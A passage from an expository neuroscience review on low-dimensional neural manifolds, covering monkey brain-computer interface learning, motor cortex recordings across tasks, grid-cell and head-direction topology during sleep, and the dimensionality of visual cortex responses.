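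### Several days of practice, and time in reverse

Sadtler and colleagues gave their monkeys an hour or two with each new decoder. In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues reported that monkeys could learn outside-manifold perturbations when trained in small steps over several days. According to *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021), some of the new activity lay inside the old manifold but outside the set of patterns the monkeys had previously used, and some lay outside the manifold. The manifold measured on one day therefore doesn't permanently limit the activity that monkeys can learn to produce.

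In 2025, Oby and colleagues tested the order of patterns instead. They used an interface to reward monkeys for moving their neural activity backwards along its usual path through state space, but the monkeys could not do it within a session. The monkeys already produced those patterns in the forward direction, so a shortage of suitable patterns cannot explain the failure.

Recurrent connections between neurons are a natural explanation. Each pattern of activity helps produce the next through these connections, so reversing the sequence would mean working against them at every step. Strong, rapidly changing input from other brain areas might still force the activity backwards. The monkeys did not learn to generate such input in the time they had, but the experiment does not establish whether their brains ever could.

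### Re-aiming

Sadtler and colleagues attributed the difference in learning to the circuit in motor cortex. In *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, Menéndez and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the original experiments, propose that the difference could arise even if that circuit can produce many more patterns. In their theory, a monkey learns a new decoder by re-aiming, which means finding a familiar movement intention that has the desired effect. If the activity for a leftward reach now moves the cursor up, the monkey learns to intend a leftward reach whenever the target is above.

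Their main argument is that monkeys seem to learn too quickly to be finding the right changes to synapses, the connections between neurons, by trial and error. Motor cortex contains trillions of synapses, and the monkey has no direct information about the decoder, so this search should be very slow. Yet monkeys master some decoders within a few hundred trials. A search over a few intentions could be that fast.

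To test the idea, the group simulated 256 motor cortical neurons with fixed, random connections. A small set of command variables θ determines the input to this network, and learning changes only those variables. For each target, the model chooses the commands that minimise

$$\lVert y(\theta) - y^*\rVert^2 + \gamma\, c(\theta)$$

where y(θ) is the decoder's output one second after the input begins, y* is the output needed to move towards the target, c(θ) is the energy cost of the input and γ is the weight given to that cost.

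During simulated calibration, the network received commands for eight directions, which varied only two command variables. It took eight dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the resulting activity. When the model later re-aimed with the same two variables, almost every activity pattern it could reach lay within those eight dimensions. Across 100 decoders of each type, it consistently made smaller errors with within-manifold perturbations than with outside-manifold ones. Outside-manifold decoders responded only weakly to the reachable patterns, so the model could not reach most targets.

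The model's connections allowed other patterns. With 15 to 20 command variables, it performed as well on outside-manifold decoders as it had on within-manifold decoders with two. Searching over so many variables would take much longer, which could explain why monkeys need days of structured training to learn outside-manifold decoders. On this view, the measured manifold reflects the inputs that happened to be used during calibration. The same concern about simple tasks motivates neural task complexity, but here it applies to learning as well as measurement.

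### A predicted bias

Re-aiming also predicts that monkeys will do better with some targets than with others. Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so activity has more room to grow than to shrink. The patterns a monkey can produce therefore form a cone around the average pattern. A new decoder converts that average pattern into a velocity in some direction, and the cursor should move fastest towards targets in that direction.

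In the model, the correlation between a target's angle from the favoured direction and the greatest progress towards it was −0.66. Menéndez and colleagues then tested for the same bias in 46 within-manifold sessions from three monkeys and found a correlation of −0.41. This result supported the model's prediction, although the correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in progress.

The theory also suggests another explanation for experiments that seemed to show the brain adjusting individual neurons. In some of these experiments, researchers rotated only some neurons' contributions to the cursor's movement. Those neurons then changed their preferred directions more than the others did, as though the monkey's brain had identified the source of the error. The model reproduced this pattern without adjusting any neuron individually when it re-aimed with more than two command variables.

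In the reviews that eLife published with the paper, one reviewer thought that a network without recurrent connections would have been enough to show most of the results, and noted that command variables alone ran into difficulty in some of the more constrained recurrent networks. The other pointed out that the within-manifold advantage largely follows from the model's assumptions, and that the paper does not directly compare its model with ones in which synapses change. This reviewer also thought the slow learning of outside-manifold decoders might be a sign of synaptic change. The authors agreed that a quantitative comparison was missing, but replied that a search over more variables would also be slow. Their model does not readily explain the lasting trace that Losey and colleagues found, unless the inputs to motor cortex also carry a memory of the recent task or its context.

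### Where network models place the limit

Other modellers have trained artificial recurrent networks on the same task, and they disagree about what makes outside-manifold perturbations hard to learn. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019) concluded that these perturbations require larger changes to the circuit's connections than within-manifold perturbations do. Feulner and Clopath found no such difference, and they attribute the disagreement to how the two studies simulated the perturbation.

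When Feulner and Clopath gave 20 networks perfect information about how each unit should correct an error, the networks learned both types of perturbation equally well. A brain would have to work out that information for itself. If the cursor drifts too far left, for example, the circuit needs an error signal that specifies which neurons should fire more and which less in order to correct the drift by changing connections. Feulner and Clopath estimated this signal from the relationship between each unit's activity and the cursor's movement.

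The estimate was good for within-manifold perturbations, where six trials of data were almost as useful as fifty. It failed for outside-manifold perturbations because the correct signal was spread over nearly all the dimensions of state space, and the estimate captured only those in which activity varied most. The available feedback therefore limits learning in this model, even though the connections could support the new patterns.

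Small steps could help the networks learn, as they did for monkeys. Feulner and Clopath added three intermediate decoders between the intuitive one and an outside-manifold one. The networks could learn each step if they had fully mastered the previous one. When they had to rely on their own imperfect learning throughout, errors accumulated and the strategy failed. The model also differs from the monkeys in that its activity keeps changing under an outside-manifold perturbation even when performance does not improve, whereas the monkeys could go straight back to the intuitive decoder.

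Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, attribute the limit on learning to the network's inputs. Their networks received continuous information about the distance between cursor and target, as a monkey does by watching the screen. In one version, only the connections carrying input into the network could change. After 200 training trials, these networks had typically recovered 90% of their lost success rate with within-manifold decoders and 40% with outside-manifold ones. When the recurrent connections changed instead, the networks recovered almost completely with both types, unlike the monkeys. They did so even though training used noisy trial-by-trial estimates of how to improve, which conflicts with Feulner and Clopath's view that imperfect feedback explains the difference.

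Gurnani and colleagues also compared the networks' activity with the monkeys'. In about three-quarters of the monkeys' within-manifold sessions, the original manifold kept at least 90% of its earlier share of the variance. The corresponding figure was 94% for networks that changed their inputs and 78% for those that changed their recurrent connections. The networks matched the monkeys less well in activity along the dimensions used by the intuitive decoder, which changed by about 40% in the networks with changing inputs but by only 5 to 20% in the monkeys.

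Gurnani and colleagues used their model to address why some within-manifold decoders are much easier to learn than others, a question the original experiment left open. Their explanation involves controllability, which is how easily inputs can push activity in a given direction. Controllability and a measure of how much the feedback-driven part of the dynamics had to change together explained about half of the variation in learning speed across all the decoders (R² of 0.52). Geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, reached an R² of 0.26 at best. Much of this explanatory power came from the average difference in learning speed between within-manifold and outside-manifold decoders. Once Gurnani and colleagues removed that difference, the dynamical measures explained 19% of the remaining variation, and the geometric ones explained none. They have yet to test these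 predictors on monkeys.

### What a failure to learn shows

The monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold decoders is evidence that a simple task does not fully explain low-dimensional activity. The new decoder rewarded different patterns, but in most sessions the monkeys still did not produce them, so something about the animals limited what they could do in an hour or two.

That limit does not necessarily come from the connections within motor cortex. Gurnani and colleagues built networks in which a separate controller sent corrections to the main network through either four or twelve channels. Networks with four channels learned outside-manifold decoders poorly, while those with twelve learned them about as well as within-manifold decoders. Activity during the familiar task had a similarly low dimension in both kinds of network, so no one could have told from recordings of that task which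 networks would struggle.

Monkeys learned to produce new patterns of neural activity over several days of training, so failing to produce a pattern in one session does not show that the circuit cannot produce it. Success after several days is also ambiguous, because the monkeys might have changed their synapses or found additional intentions to re-aim with.

Menéndez and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish re-aiming from synaptic change. Experimenters would first record motor cortex activity during a wide range of natural movements, to map every pattern that the monkey's existing intentions can produce. In the model, these patterns fill only about twelve dimensions, however many command variables it uses. They would then introduce a decoder that requires patterns outside this set. A monkey that only re-aims should fail to learn it, whereas changes to synapses could allow the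 monkey to produce the new patterns.

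## Motor cortex recordings across different tasks

Experimenters can have an animal perform several tasks and check whether its neural activity lies on the same manifold in all of them, instead of rewarding the animal for new activity patterns through a brain-computer interface.

Researchers compare the orientation of manifolds as well as their dimension, because activity during two tasks can be two-dimensional without occupying the same two dimensions. For example, the activity of three neurons might trace a flat ring in the plane of neurons A and B during one task, and an identical ring in the plane of B and C during another. Principal angles measure how much the orientations of the two planes differ. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those two within their respective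 planes. In this example, the first angle is 0°, because both planes contain B's axis, and the second is 90°, the angle between the axes of A and C.

The alignment index is a simpler measure. It is the variance in one task's activity that the other task's manifold captures, divided by the variance that the first task's own manifold captures. The index is 1 for identical manifolds, 0 for manifolds at right angles and 0.5 for the two rings.

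### Wrist and grasping tasks

In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) recorded 45 to 91 units per session from the hand area of primary motor cortex in three macaques. In the wrist tasks, monkeys steered a cursor by twisting against a fixed device, or by moving the wrist either freely or against an elastic load. In the grasping tasks, they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball and dropped it into a container.

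Individual units behaved very differently from task to task. The average correlation between a unit's activity in two tasks was only 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The manifolds still had similar orientations. Their first three principal angles averaged 8°, 11° and 15°, far below the significance thresholds of 31°, 39° and 45°, which came from surrogate data that kept the recording's structure over time and across targets but not across neurons. The average alignment index was 0.83.

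Muscle activity was much less aligned across tasks, so similar muscle commands do not explain the similar manifolds. Gallego and colleagues think such well-preserved patterns are unlikely to be mere by-products of the tasks, and suggest that they arise from the network's connections.

Gallego and colleagues compared only the activity captured by twelve principal components per task, which accounted for 73% of the variance on average. Results were similar with 8 to 15 components. An alignment index of 0.83 therefore means that one task's manifold captured about 61% of the total variance in another task. They compared wrist tasks only with each other, and did the same for grasping tasks, because the two sets came from different monkeys or different electrode arrays. They expected the two sets to share many patterns but could not test this. In an earlier mouse experiment by another group, the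 manifolds for reaching and treadmill walking were at right angles. Gallego and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to motor cortex being less directly involved in treadmill walking.

Movements can also differ in how neural activity changes over time. Suresh and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, compared two monkeys that reached for targets with others that kept their arms still and grasped objects brought by a robot. They reduced the activity to ten components and tested how well its current state predicted how it would change next. A linear rule worked well for reaching but poorly for grasping, even though the dimension of the activity did not differ starkly between the two. Grasping may depend more on inputs from other brain areas. However, this analysis used fewer than 60 motor cortical neurons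 from each grasping monkey, and the researchers could not rule out that grasping has consistent dynamics spread over many more dimensions.

### From the laboratory to the cage

In *Low-dimensional neural manifolds for the control of constrained and unconstrained movements*, Altan, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked whether the low dimensionality of motor cortex activity was a by-product of laboratory training. Two monkeys performed trained grasps while seated in a chair. They also moved freely in a two-metre cage, where they walked over bars and took treats through holes in the door. A wireless transmitter sent the signals from a 96-electrode array.

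The researchers first removed noise with an artificial network, then estimated both kinds of dimension from 75-second segments. They estimated the embedding dimension with parallel analysis, which shuffles each channel's activity in time to destroy the correlations between channels. It then counts how many eigenvalues of the real data exceed nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

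For the intrinsic dimension they compared each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, then on a manifold of intrinsic dimension d

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

The second-nearest neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the nearest for half of the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a sheet and one in 32 on a five-dimensional manifold.

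| | Monkey P | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension, laboratory | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Embedding dimension, cage | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Intrinsic dimension, laboratory | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Intrinsic dimension, cage | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Altan and colleagues describe the dimension of neural activity in the cage as only slightly higher, and conclude that low dimension is characteristic of motor cortex. That description fits the intrinsic dimension, which rose by 30% and 21%, but the embedding dimension rose by 43% and 59%, a substantial increase for two everyday behaviours. Estimates of intrinsic dimension levelled off once the analysis included 20 to 35 neurons, but estimates of embedding dimension were still rising when it included every recorded neuron, so the true embedding dimensions are probably higher.

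Decoders predicted muscle activity as accurately from a few dimensions as from the whole recording, with an accuracy of about 0.41 in both cases, where 1 is perfect. The remaining dimensions may carry no signal that the muscles use, or they may carry one that these simple decoders could not detect. The researchers did not test whether the monkeys used the same dimensions in the chair and in the cage.

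### Five kinds of walking

In *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (Borgognon, Macellari et al., 2025), two macaques walked along a corridor, on a treadmill, over obstacles, up and down a staircase, and across a ladder with uneven rungs. They did all five tasks within about two hours. Electrode arrays recorded from the leg regions of dorsal premotor cortex (which helps plan movements), primary motor cortex, and primary somatosensory cortex (which receives signals from the body).

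The researchers counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, first for each task and then for all five together. If every task used the same manifold, pooling the tasks would not increase the number. If the five manifolds were orthogonal, the pooled data would need more than ten dimensions in each area.

| | Dorsal premotor | Primary motor | Primary somatosensory |
|---|---|---|---|
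| Dimensions for a single task | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Dimensions for all five tasks | 8.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Average alignment index between tasks | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Variance in dimensions dominated by activity common to all tasks | 20% | 56% | 68% |

The results lie between the two extremes and differ between motor areas. Borgognon and colleagues propose that premotor cortex determines what each task requires, and that primary motor cortex then produces commands that vary less between tasks. Recording from a single site could therefore make the motor system seem more or less flexible than it is.

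They also checked whether a single step was too short to reveal more than four dimensions. They divided the average step duration, 942 milliseconds, by the 128-millisecond width of their smoothing filter, which gave a ceiling of about 7.4 dimensions. Neural task complexity is calculated similarly, but with the activity's own correlation time instead of the filter's width. If the activity changed more slowly than the filter allowed, the real ceiling would be lower and closer to the measured values.

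### One direction of force, many dimensions

The constrained-manifold view, which remains influential, holds that motor cortex uses a small, fixed set of activity patterns and combines them differently for each movement. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, puts task-relevant motor activity at a few to a dozen dimensions. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) propose the opposing flexible-repertoire hypothesis, that motor cortex has learned many separate computations, or subskills. Each subskill has its own region and dimensions of state space, which prevents subskills from interfering with one another. An animal can use several subskills one after another or at the same time, so the total number of dimensions may be very large.

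The two views make opposite predictions for a physically simple task that requires several control strategies. Amematsro and colleagues trained two macaques to push forward on a fixed handle. Harder pushes raised a Pac-Man icon on a screen, and the monkeys earned juice or water by keeping it on a scrolling path of dots. Monkey C learned 12 force profiles and monkey I learned 11. The profiles included steady pushes, slow and fast ramps, oscillations at different frequencies and a "chirp" whose frequency changed.

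The monkeys' errors suggested different strategies. When the force changed slowly, errors shrank steadily over about 300 milliseconds, as though the monkeys were watching the icon and correcting its position. During fast oscillations, errors disappeared and then returned, as though the monkeys were producing a learned rhythm that did not quite match the target.

The researchers pooled recordings from many sessions to obtain 1,257 neurons in monkey C and 864 in monkey I. They also recorded 134 motor units from monkey C's muscles. A motor unit is a nerve cell in the spinal cord together with the muscle fibres it controls, so its spikes are part of the final command to the muscle. Explaining 90% of the variance took more than 75 principal components for each monkey's cortical neurons, but only 4 for the motor units.

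The cortical dimensions also changed with the force profile. The researchers sorted the profiles into groups, such as steady pushes and fast oscillations, and calculated the alignment index for each pair of groups. For motor units, the index was above 0.75 for every pair. In cortex, it averaged 0.41 for monkey C and 0.51 for monkey I, and between steady pushes and fast oscillations it was 0.14 and 0.35, respectively.

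To see what the extra dimensions were doing, Amematsro and colleagues used a method designed to find factors (shared patterns of activity) that are active only some of the time. They found about 26 factors in monkey C and 24 in monkey I. Each force profile engaged six or seven of them on average. In monkey C, one group of factors became active during slow increases in force and another during slow decreases. A slow oscillation engaged the two groups in turn. The flexible-repertoire hypothesis predicts this reuse.

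Force could be decoded accurately from the cortex, with an R² of 0.99 and 0.96 in the two monkeys, but the state-space direction used to decode it contained at most 13% and 7% of the variance in neural activity. Most of the activity therefore lay in the null space of the force readout.

### The same force from different activity

In a second experiment, the monkeys also learned an inverted version of the task. Pushing harder moved the icon down, and the path of dots was upside down too, so both versions required the same force over time. The monkeys needed extensive practice before they could switch between the two versions from trial to trial.

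Neural activity differed between the two versions even though the forces were closely matched. The activity traced a path of nearly the same shape in each version, but the two paths lay in different places and partly in different dimensions. Shifting and rotating one path aligned it almost exactly with the other.

The forces were not perfectly identical, so the researchers ran a control experiment with monkey C. They gradually weakened the link between force and icon height until the monkey had to push 67% harder for the same height. Neural activity changed much less than it had between the normal and inverted versions, even though force changed far more. The visual display could still have affected motor cortex directly, since the inverted version used dots of a different colour. Amematsro and colleagues consider this unlikely because they had previously found similar activity when different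 visual cues prompted the same reach.

This experiment is harder to reconcile with the constrained-manifold view than the count of 75 components is, because its result does not depend on where the researchers set a variance threshold. If motor cortex simply combined a fixed set of patterns to produce the required force, its activity should have been nearly the same whenever the force was the same.

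Styr, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a richer natural movement in *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*. They recorded 81 to 416 units at a time from five bats, which have about twenty joint angles to control in each wing. About half of the units were silent on at least half of the wingbeats, and the set of active units changed gradually over successive wingbeats as the wing movements changed. They describe the activity as high-dimensional. Unlike in the force task, however, the movement itself was varied, so both its complexity and a large repertoire of strategies could have contributed to the high dimensionality.

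### How far the results conflict

The most quoted figures, about 5 to 12 dimensions in most studies and more than 75 in one, come from very different analyses.

| | Gallego and colleagues | Altan and colleagues | Borgognon and colleagues | Amematsro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units or channels analysed | 45–91 | At most 96 | 32 | 1,257 and 864 |
| Data | Single trials | 75-second segments | Steps of about 0.9 seconds | Averages of trials lasting 2.25–6 seconds |
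| Rule for counting dimensions | Fixed in advance | Comparison with shuffled data; distances between neighbours | 90% of variance | 90% of variance |
| Dimensions in primary motor cortex | 12, with 73% of variance | 6–10 embedding, 5–7 intrinsic | About 5 for all tasks | More than 75 |

An analysis of 32 channels could not have found 75 dimensions. The number of neurons is only part of the explanation, though, because four components were enough to describe the activity of 134 motor units.

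The number of components also depends on the variance threshold. Gallego and colleagues would have needed more than twelve to reach 90%. A strict threshold may include small signals that matter for behaviour. *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) describes a simulated body whose controller needed at least 120 components of muscle activity to reach 95% of its performance at a penalty kick, although many of them explained little variance. But a strict threshold can also include noise, which is spread over many dimensions. Noise was a greater concern in monkey I, where neurons' firing ranges were on average 13 times the error in the estimated rates, compared with 32 times in monkey C. The 24 to 26 factors may therefore be a better guide than the 75 components to the number of clearly resolved signals, although Amematsro and colleagues point out that there may be more factors than they could resolve.

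Even a dimension above 75 would not contradict the theory of neural task complexity, because the bound can be high when the monkey pushes in only one direction. If each of monkey C's 12 profiles lasted only 2.25 seconds, the shortest trial length, they would cover 27 seconds in total. If the profiles were also unrelated and the correlation time were 126 milliseconds, as in Gao and colleagues' monkey H, the bound would be about 170 dimensions, compared with 10.5 for monkey H's reaches.

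This estimate is rough, since some trials were longer and the steady pushes and repeated oscillations were less varied than assumed. The bound also applies to the participation ratio, which is usually smaller than the number of components needed for 90% of the variance. Still, the estimate shows that pushing in one direction with many different rhythms can be a richer task than reaching briefly in eight directions. Motor unit activity had only four dimensions across the same profiles, so the extra dimensions in cortex must reflect something besides the force produced.

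The studies disagree more about orientation. Gallego and colleagues found an average alignment index of 0.83, while the averages in primary motor cortex were 0.47 across the walking tasks and 0.41 and 0.51 across groups of force profiles. Some of the gap may come from the choice of twelve dimensions, since larger subspaces overlap more easily. Amematsro and colleagues suggest that the wrist and grasping tasks reused the same subskills. In their data, slow oscillations and slow ramps had an alignment index of 0.81 in both monkeys, almost as high as Gallego and colleagues' average.

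That explanation risks becoming circular if researchers use alignment to judge whether tasks share subskills. Amematsro and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring strategy from behaviour alone. They fitted a model of how each monkey corrected its errors under one force profile and tested how well it predicted behaviour under another. When the strategies for two profiles were less similar, their average neural activity was farther apart in state space, and strategy explained these distances better than differences in force did. A similar measurement in the wrist and grasping tasks would test whether those tasks share subskills.

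The two views also agree more about single movements than about an animal's whole repertoire. Amematsro and colleagues accept that activity may stay on a low-dimensional manifold while an animal uses one subskill. This fits the interface experiments, in which monkeys mostly reused existing patterns when they had an hour or two to learn. The monkeys in the inverted force task practised extensively, which may have given them time to develop new patterns.

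Neither the low dimension of neural activity nor a change in its orientation is enough to identify the wiring that produced it. In *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) calculated the dimension of activity in randomly connected networks and found that it matched recordings from primate motor cortex once they allowed for the short recording time. With recordings that short, very different networks would give similarly low values. They propose comparing orientation across behaviours instead, because it can be more sensitive to the network's structure. But activity in their random networks also changed orientation when the input changed. To show that the brain has dedicated subskills, researchers would therefore need to find changes in orientation that differ from those a random network would produce.

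## Recordings during sleep, spontaneous activity and rich stimulation

A sleeping animal has no task and receives little information from its senses. If its neural activity still occupies the same manifold as when it was awake, the simplicity of the task cannot explain that manifold. Activity in two groups of neurons involved in navigation does stay on the same manifold during sleep, which is the strongest evidence from recordings that circuits can shape manifolds.

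### Why theory predicted a ring and a torus

Head-direction cells fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that these cells form a continuous attractor network. In a simple version, cells that prefer similar directions excite one another and inhibit the rest, which produces a single "bump" of activity centred on one direction. The bump is equally stable at every direction, and signals about head turns shift it as the animal turns. The stable patterns of activity therefore form a ring in state space, and activity that strays from the ring should return to it.

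A grid cell fires at places that form a regular triangular lattice across an arena. Grid cells come in modules, and the lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. If a rat walks one spacing along a lattice direction, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate, so the population activity completes a loop. The same happens along a second direction at 60° to the first. Activity that loops in two independent directions lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, point out that flat space does not have this shape, so the cells cannot simply inherit the torus from the space they represent.

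### How to find a hole in a cloud of points

Rings and tori differ in their topology, the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching. Researchers detect these properties with persistent homology or the closely related persistent cohomology. They place a ball around each data point and gradually enlarge the balls, recording when holes appear in the merged shape and when they fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the manifold, while noise mostly produces short-lived ones.

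If twelve points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 5, neighbouring points are about 2.6 apart, so the balls around them join into a closed ring when their radius reaches 1.3. The hole in the middle lasts until the radius reaches 5, when the balls meet at the centre. A ring yields one connected piece and one circular hole that lasts over a wide range of radii. A torus yields one piece, two circular holes (one around the tube and one around the whole doughnut) and one enclosed cavity. The method does not require the manifold to be flat, which matters because principal component analysis often fails to reveal the head-direction ring.

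### The head-direction ring in waking and sleep

Researchers found the predicted ring in recordings from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus in seven mice. As the mice foraged in an open space, at least five behavioural variables varied freely, including both position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turning. Yet the activity formed a loop with an intrinsic dimension of one. The researchers fitted a curve to the loop without using heading data, and distance along the curve closely matched the animal's heading. In one mouse, position on the ring accounted for about 94% of the covariation between neurons.

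The ring was almost identical during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. The activity wandered around it in a random walk and no longer followed the direction of the head. When the activity left the ring, it tended to return, as the attractor theory predicts. It wandered 20 to 50 times faster than a network model predicted from independent noise in each neuron, which suggests that the circuit receives input that pushes activity along the ring.

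Other analyses support the result. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* used published recordings from the same nucleus and the postsubiculum, a connected cortical area, and found one connected piece and one hole during both waking and REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* also describes a ring in the postsubiculum in both states.

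The ring broke down in non-REM sleep, when activity spread over a cone. The angle around the cone still represented a head direction, while distance from the tip reflected the total firing rate, which rises and falls slowly in this stage. The waking ring was at the cone's rim. A model attractor network with fixed connections reproduced the cone when the input shared by all its neurons fluctuated. A stable ring may therefore require steady input as well as the right wiring. The recordings do not show whether that wiring lies within the thalamus or in loops connecting it to other areas.

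### The grid-cell torus

A torus has far more positions than a ring, so detecting it took larger recordings. Gardner and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in and around the medial entorhinal cortex of three rats and identified six grid modules. They analysed 65 to 149 cells per module while the rats foraged in a square arena, leaving out cells that were also strongly tuned to head direction. The activity of all six modules had the holes of a torus. These holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 surrogate versions of the data, made by shifting each cell's spike times to break the relationships between cells.

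The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. The track distorted the cells' regular firing patterns in physical space, but the torus remained, and each cell kept roughly the same place on it. A cell's preferred position on the torus moved by an average of 32° between the arena and the track, compared with 136° when the researchers shuffled the cells.

The torus appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module lacked it in both stages, perhaps because the recording contained only 72 suitable cells. Another lacked it only in slow-wave sleep. That module contained a mixture of cell types, and the torus reappeared when Gardner and colleagues analysed only the 69 cells that fired in bursts.

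The same surface appears when the task has fewer dimensions than the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes a two-dimensional torus in the grid cell activity of mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed and could move only forwards or backwards along a virtual track. Position on the track did not completely determine the activity, as it would if the activity followed a line wound many times around the torus. The relationship between the torus and the track shifted when experimenters changed the visual display, and sometimes when the display stayed the same.

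### What the torus reveals about wiring

Gardner and colleagues considered the rival explanation that grid cells inherit their patterns from other neurons through feedforward connections. Such a model can also produce a torus, but it doesn't predict that the torus will persist when relationships between hippocampal place cells, which represent location, change between environments and during sleep. The researchers therefore favour an explanation based on connections within the grid-cell network, although feedforward input could contribute.

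As in Pezon and colleagues' models, we cannot infer how those connections are arranged from the shape of the activity alone. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, model cells connected in a one-dimensional arrangement produced activity on a two-dimensional torus, because feedforward input helped shape the activity.

Detecting the torus also depends on spike timing. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, shifted the recorded spikes by small random amounts. Shifts of around 100 milliseconds made little difference, but shifts of up to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus while leaving the cells' hexagonal firing maps largely intact. They conclude that brain rhythms play a key role in making the torus visible. An analysis could therefore fail to find a torus because of weak rhythms or coarse timing, even if the underlying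 connections are intact.

### Natural images in mouse visual cortex

Visual cortex has to distinguish a very wide range of scenes, and its activity has many more dimensions. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, imaged about 10,000 neurons at a time in awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images twice each.

The researchers showed each image twice to separate responses to the images from noise. They found the principal components using responses to the first presentation, then measured how strongly the two sets of responses varied together along each component. Activity that depends on the image should recur, while unrelated fluctuations should differ between presentations and cancel out on average. Ordinary principal component analysis would count both the image responses and the unrelated fluctuations as variance.

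The reliable variance followed a power law, with the variance of the *n*th component roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. Such a spectrum has no natural cutoff, and different measures of dimension give very different values for it. With 1,000 components following this law exactly, the participation ratio is only 34, but it takes about 470 components to reach 90% of the variance.

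Natural images have a power-law spectrum of their own, which the neurons might have copied. Stringer and colleagues removed it by whitening the images, a process that evens out their variance across dimensions, and the neural power law remained. They proposed that it reflects a need for smoothness. A slowly falling spectrum lets neurons represent fine differences between images, but if it falls too slowly, tiny changes in an image will cause large changes in activity. They proved that if the variance of the *n*th component is proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, a smooth code for stimuli with *d* dimensions requires roughly

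$$\alpha \ge 1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

For natural images, *d* is very large and the limit is close to 1, so the observed spectrum falls about as slowly as smoothness allows. The limit rises to 1.25 for eight-dimensional stimuli, 1.5 for four-dimensional ones and 3 for one-dimensional ones.

Stringer and colleagues tested this prediction using natural images reduced to eight or four dimensions, and striped patterns (gratings) that varied only in orientation. The spectrum fell faster as the stimuli became simpler, in line with the theory. All the recordings came from the same brain area, so its wiring alone cannot account for the difference. Gao and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about monkeys reaching for targets.

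Researchers still debate the shape of the spectrum. Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the mouse data in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* and argue that two power laws fit better than one, with variance falling off more steeply in later components than Stringer and colleagues estimated. If so, the activity is more concentrated in its leading dimensions. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaque primary visual cortex, but from only 166 neurons, too few to establish the exponent firmly.

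### Complex stimuli and no stimulus

In *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016) varied stimulus complexity. They showed macaques gratings drifting in twelve directions, 30° apart, and averaged the responses over repeated presentations. Activity for two neighbouring directions had 1.62 times as many dimensions as activity for one. The ratio would have been 1 if both directions used the same dimensions and 2 if they shared none.

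Cowley and colleagues also showed two monkeys three films, one each of gratings, natural scenes and random visual noise. Explaining 90% of the variance in the films' pixels took 24, 64 and 459 components, respectively. The dimension of the neural responses rose in the same order in both monkeys. The recordings could not have shown 459 dimensions, because they covered only 61 and 81 neurons. Cowley and colleagues make no claims about the absolute values, which depend on their thresholds.

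A richer stimulus can therefore raise the dimension, but going from no stimulus to a simple one can lower it. Mazzucato and colleagues recorded from the gustatory cortex of rats, the area that processes taste. They compared the five seconds after a salty, sweet, sour or bitter solution reached the tongue with five-second periods between trials, when the rats were tasting nothing. The dimension grew with the number of neurons in both cases, but significantly faster between trials. The 167 neurons were spread over 27 recordings, or about six each, so the results show how the growth rates compare but give little indication of the dimension of the whole area.

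These results differ partly because Cowley and colleagues averaged over repetitions, whereas Mazzucato and colleagues kept individual trials, including activity the brain generates itself. A taste may add some dimensions related to the stimulus while suppressing a greater variety of internal activity.

Mazzucato and colleagues reproduced their results with a model network whose neurons formed strongly connected clusters. If each pair of neurons within a cluster has correlation ρ and different clusters are independent, the participation ratio of a network with *Q* equally sized clusters cannot exceed *Q*/ρ², which is *Q* times the limit for a network without clusters. The wiring affects this limit by determining the number of clusters, while the stimulus affects how close the participation ratio comes to it. Dahmen and colleagues likewise found that activity in mouse cortex moves between states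 with different dimensions.

### A million neurons

Recording more neurons can reveal dimensions that a small sample misses. In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. The mice had no task and could run on a treadmill or groom themselves while cameras filmed them.

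Without repeated stimuli, the researchers could not compare two responses to the same image. They used shared variance component analysis, which compares two groups of neurons instead. It works in four steps:

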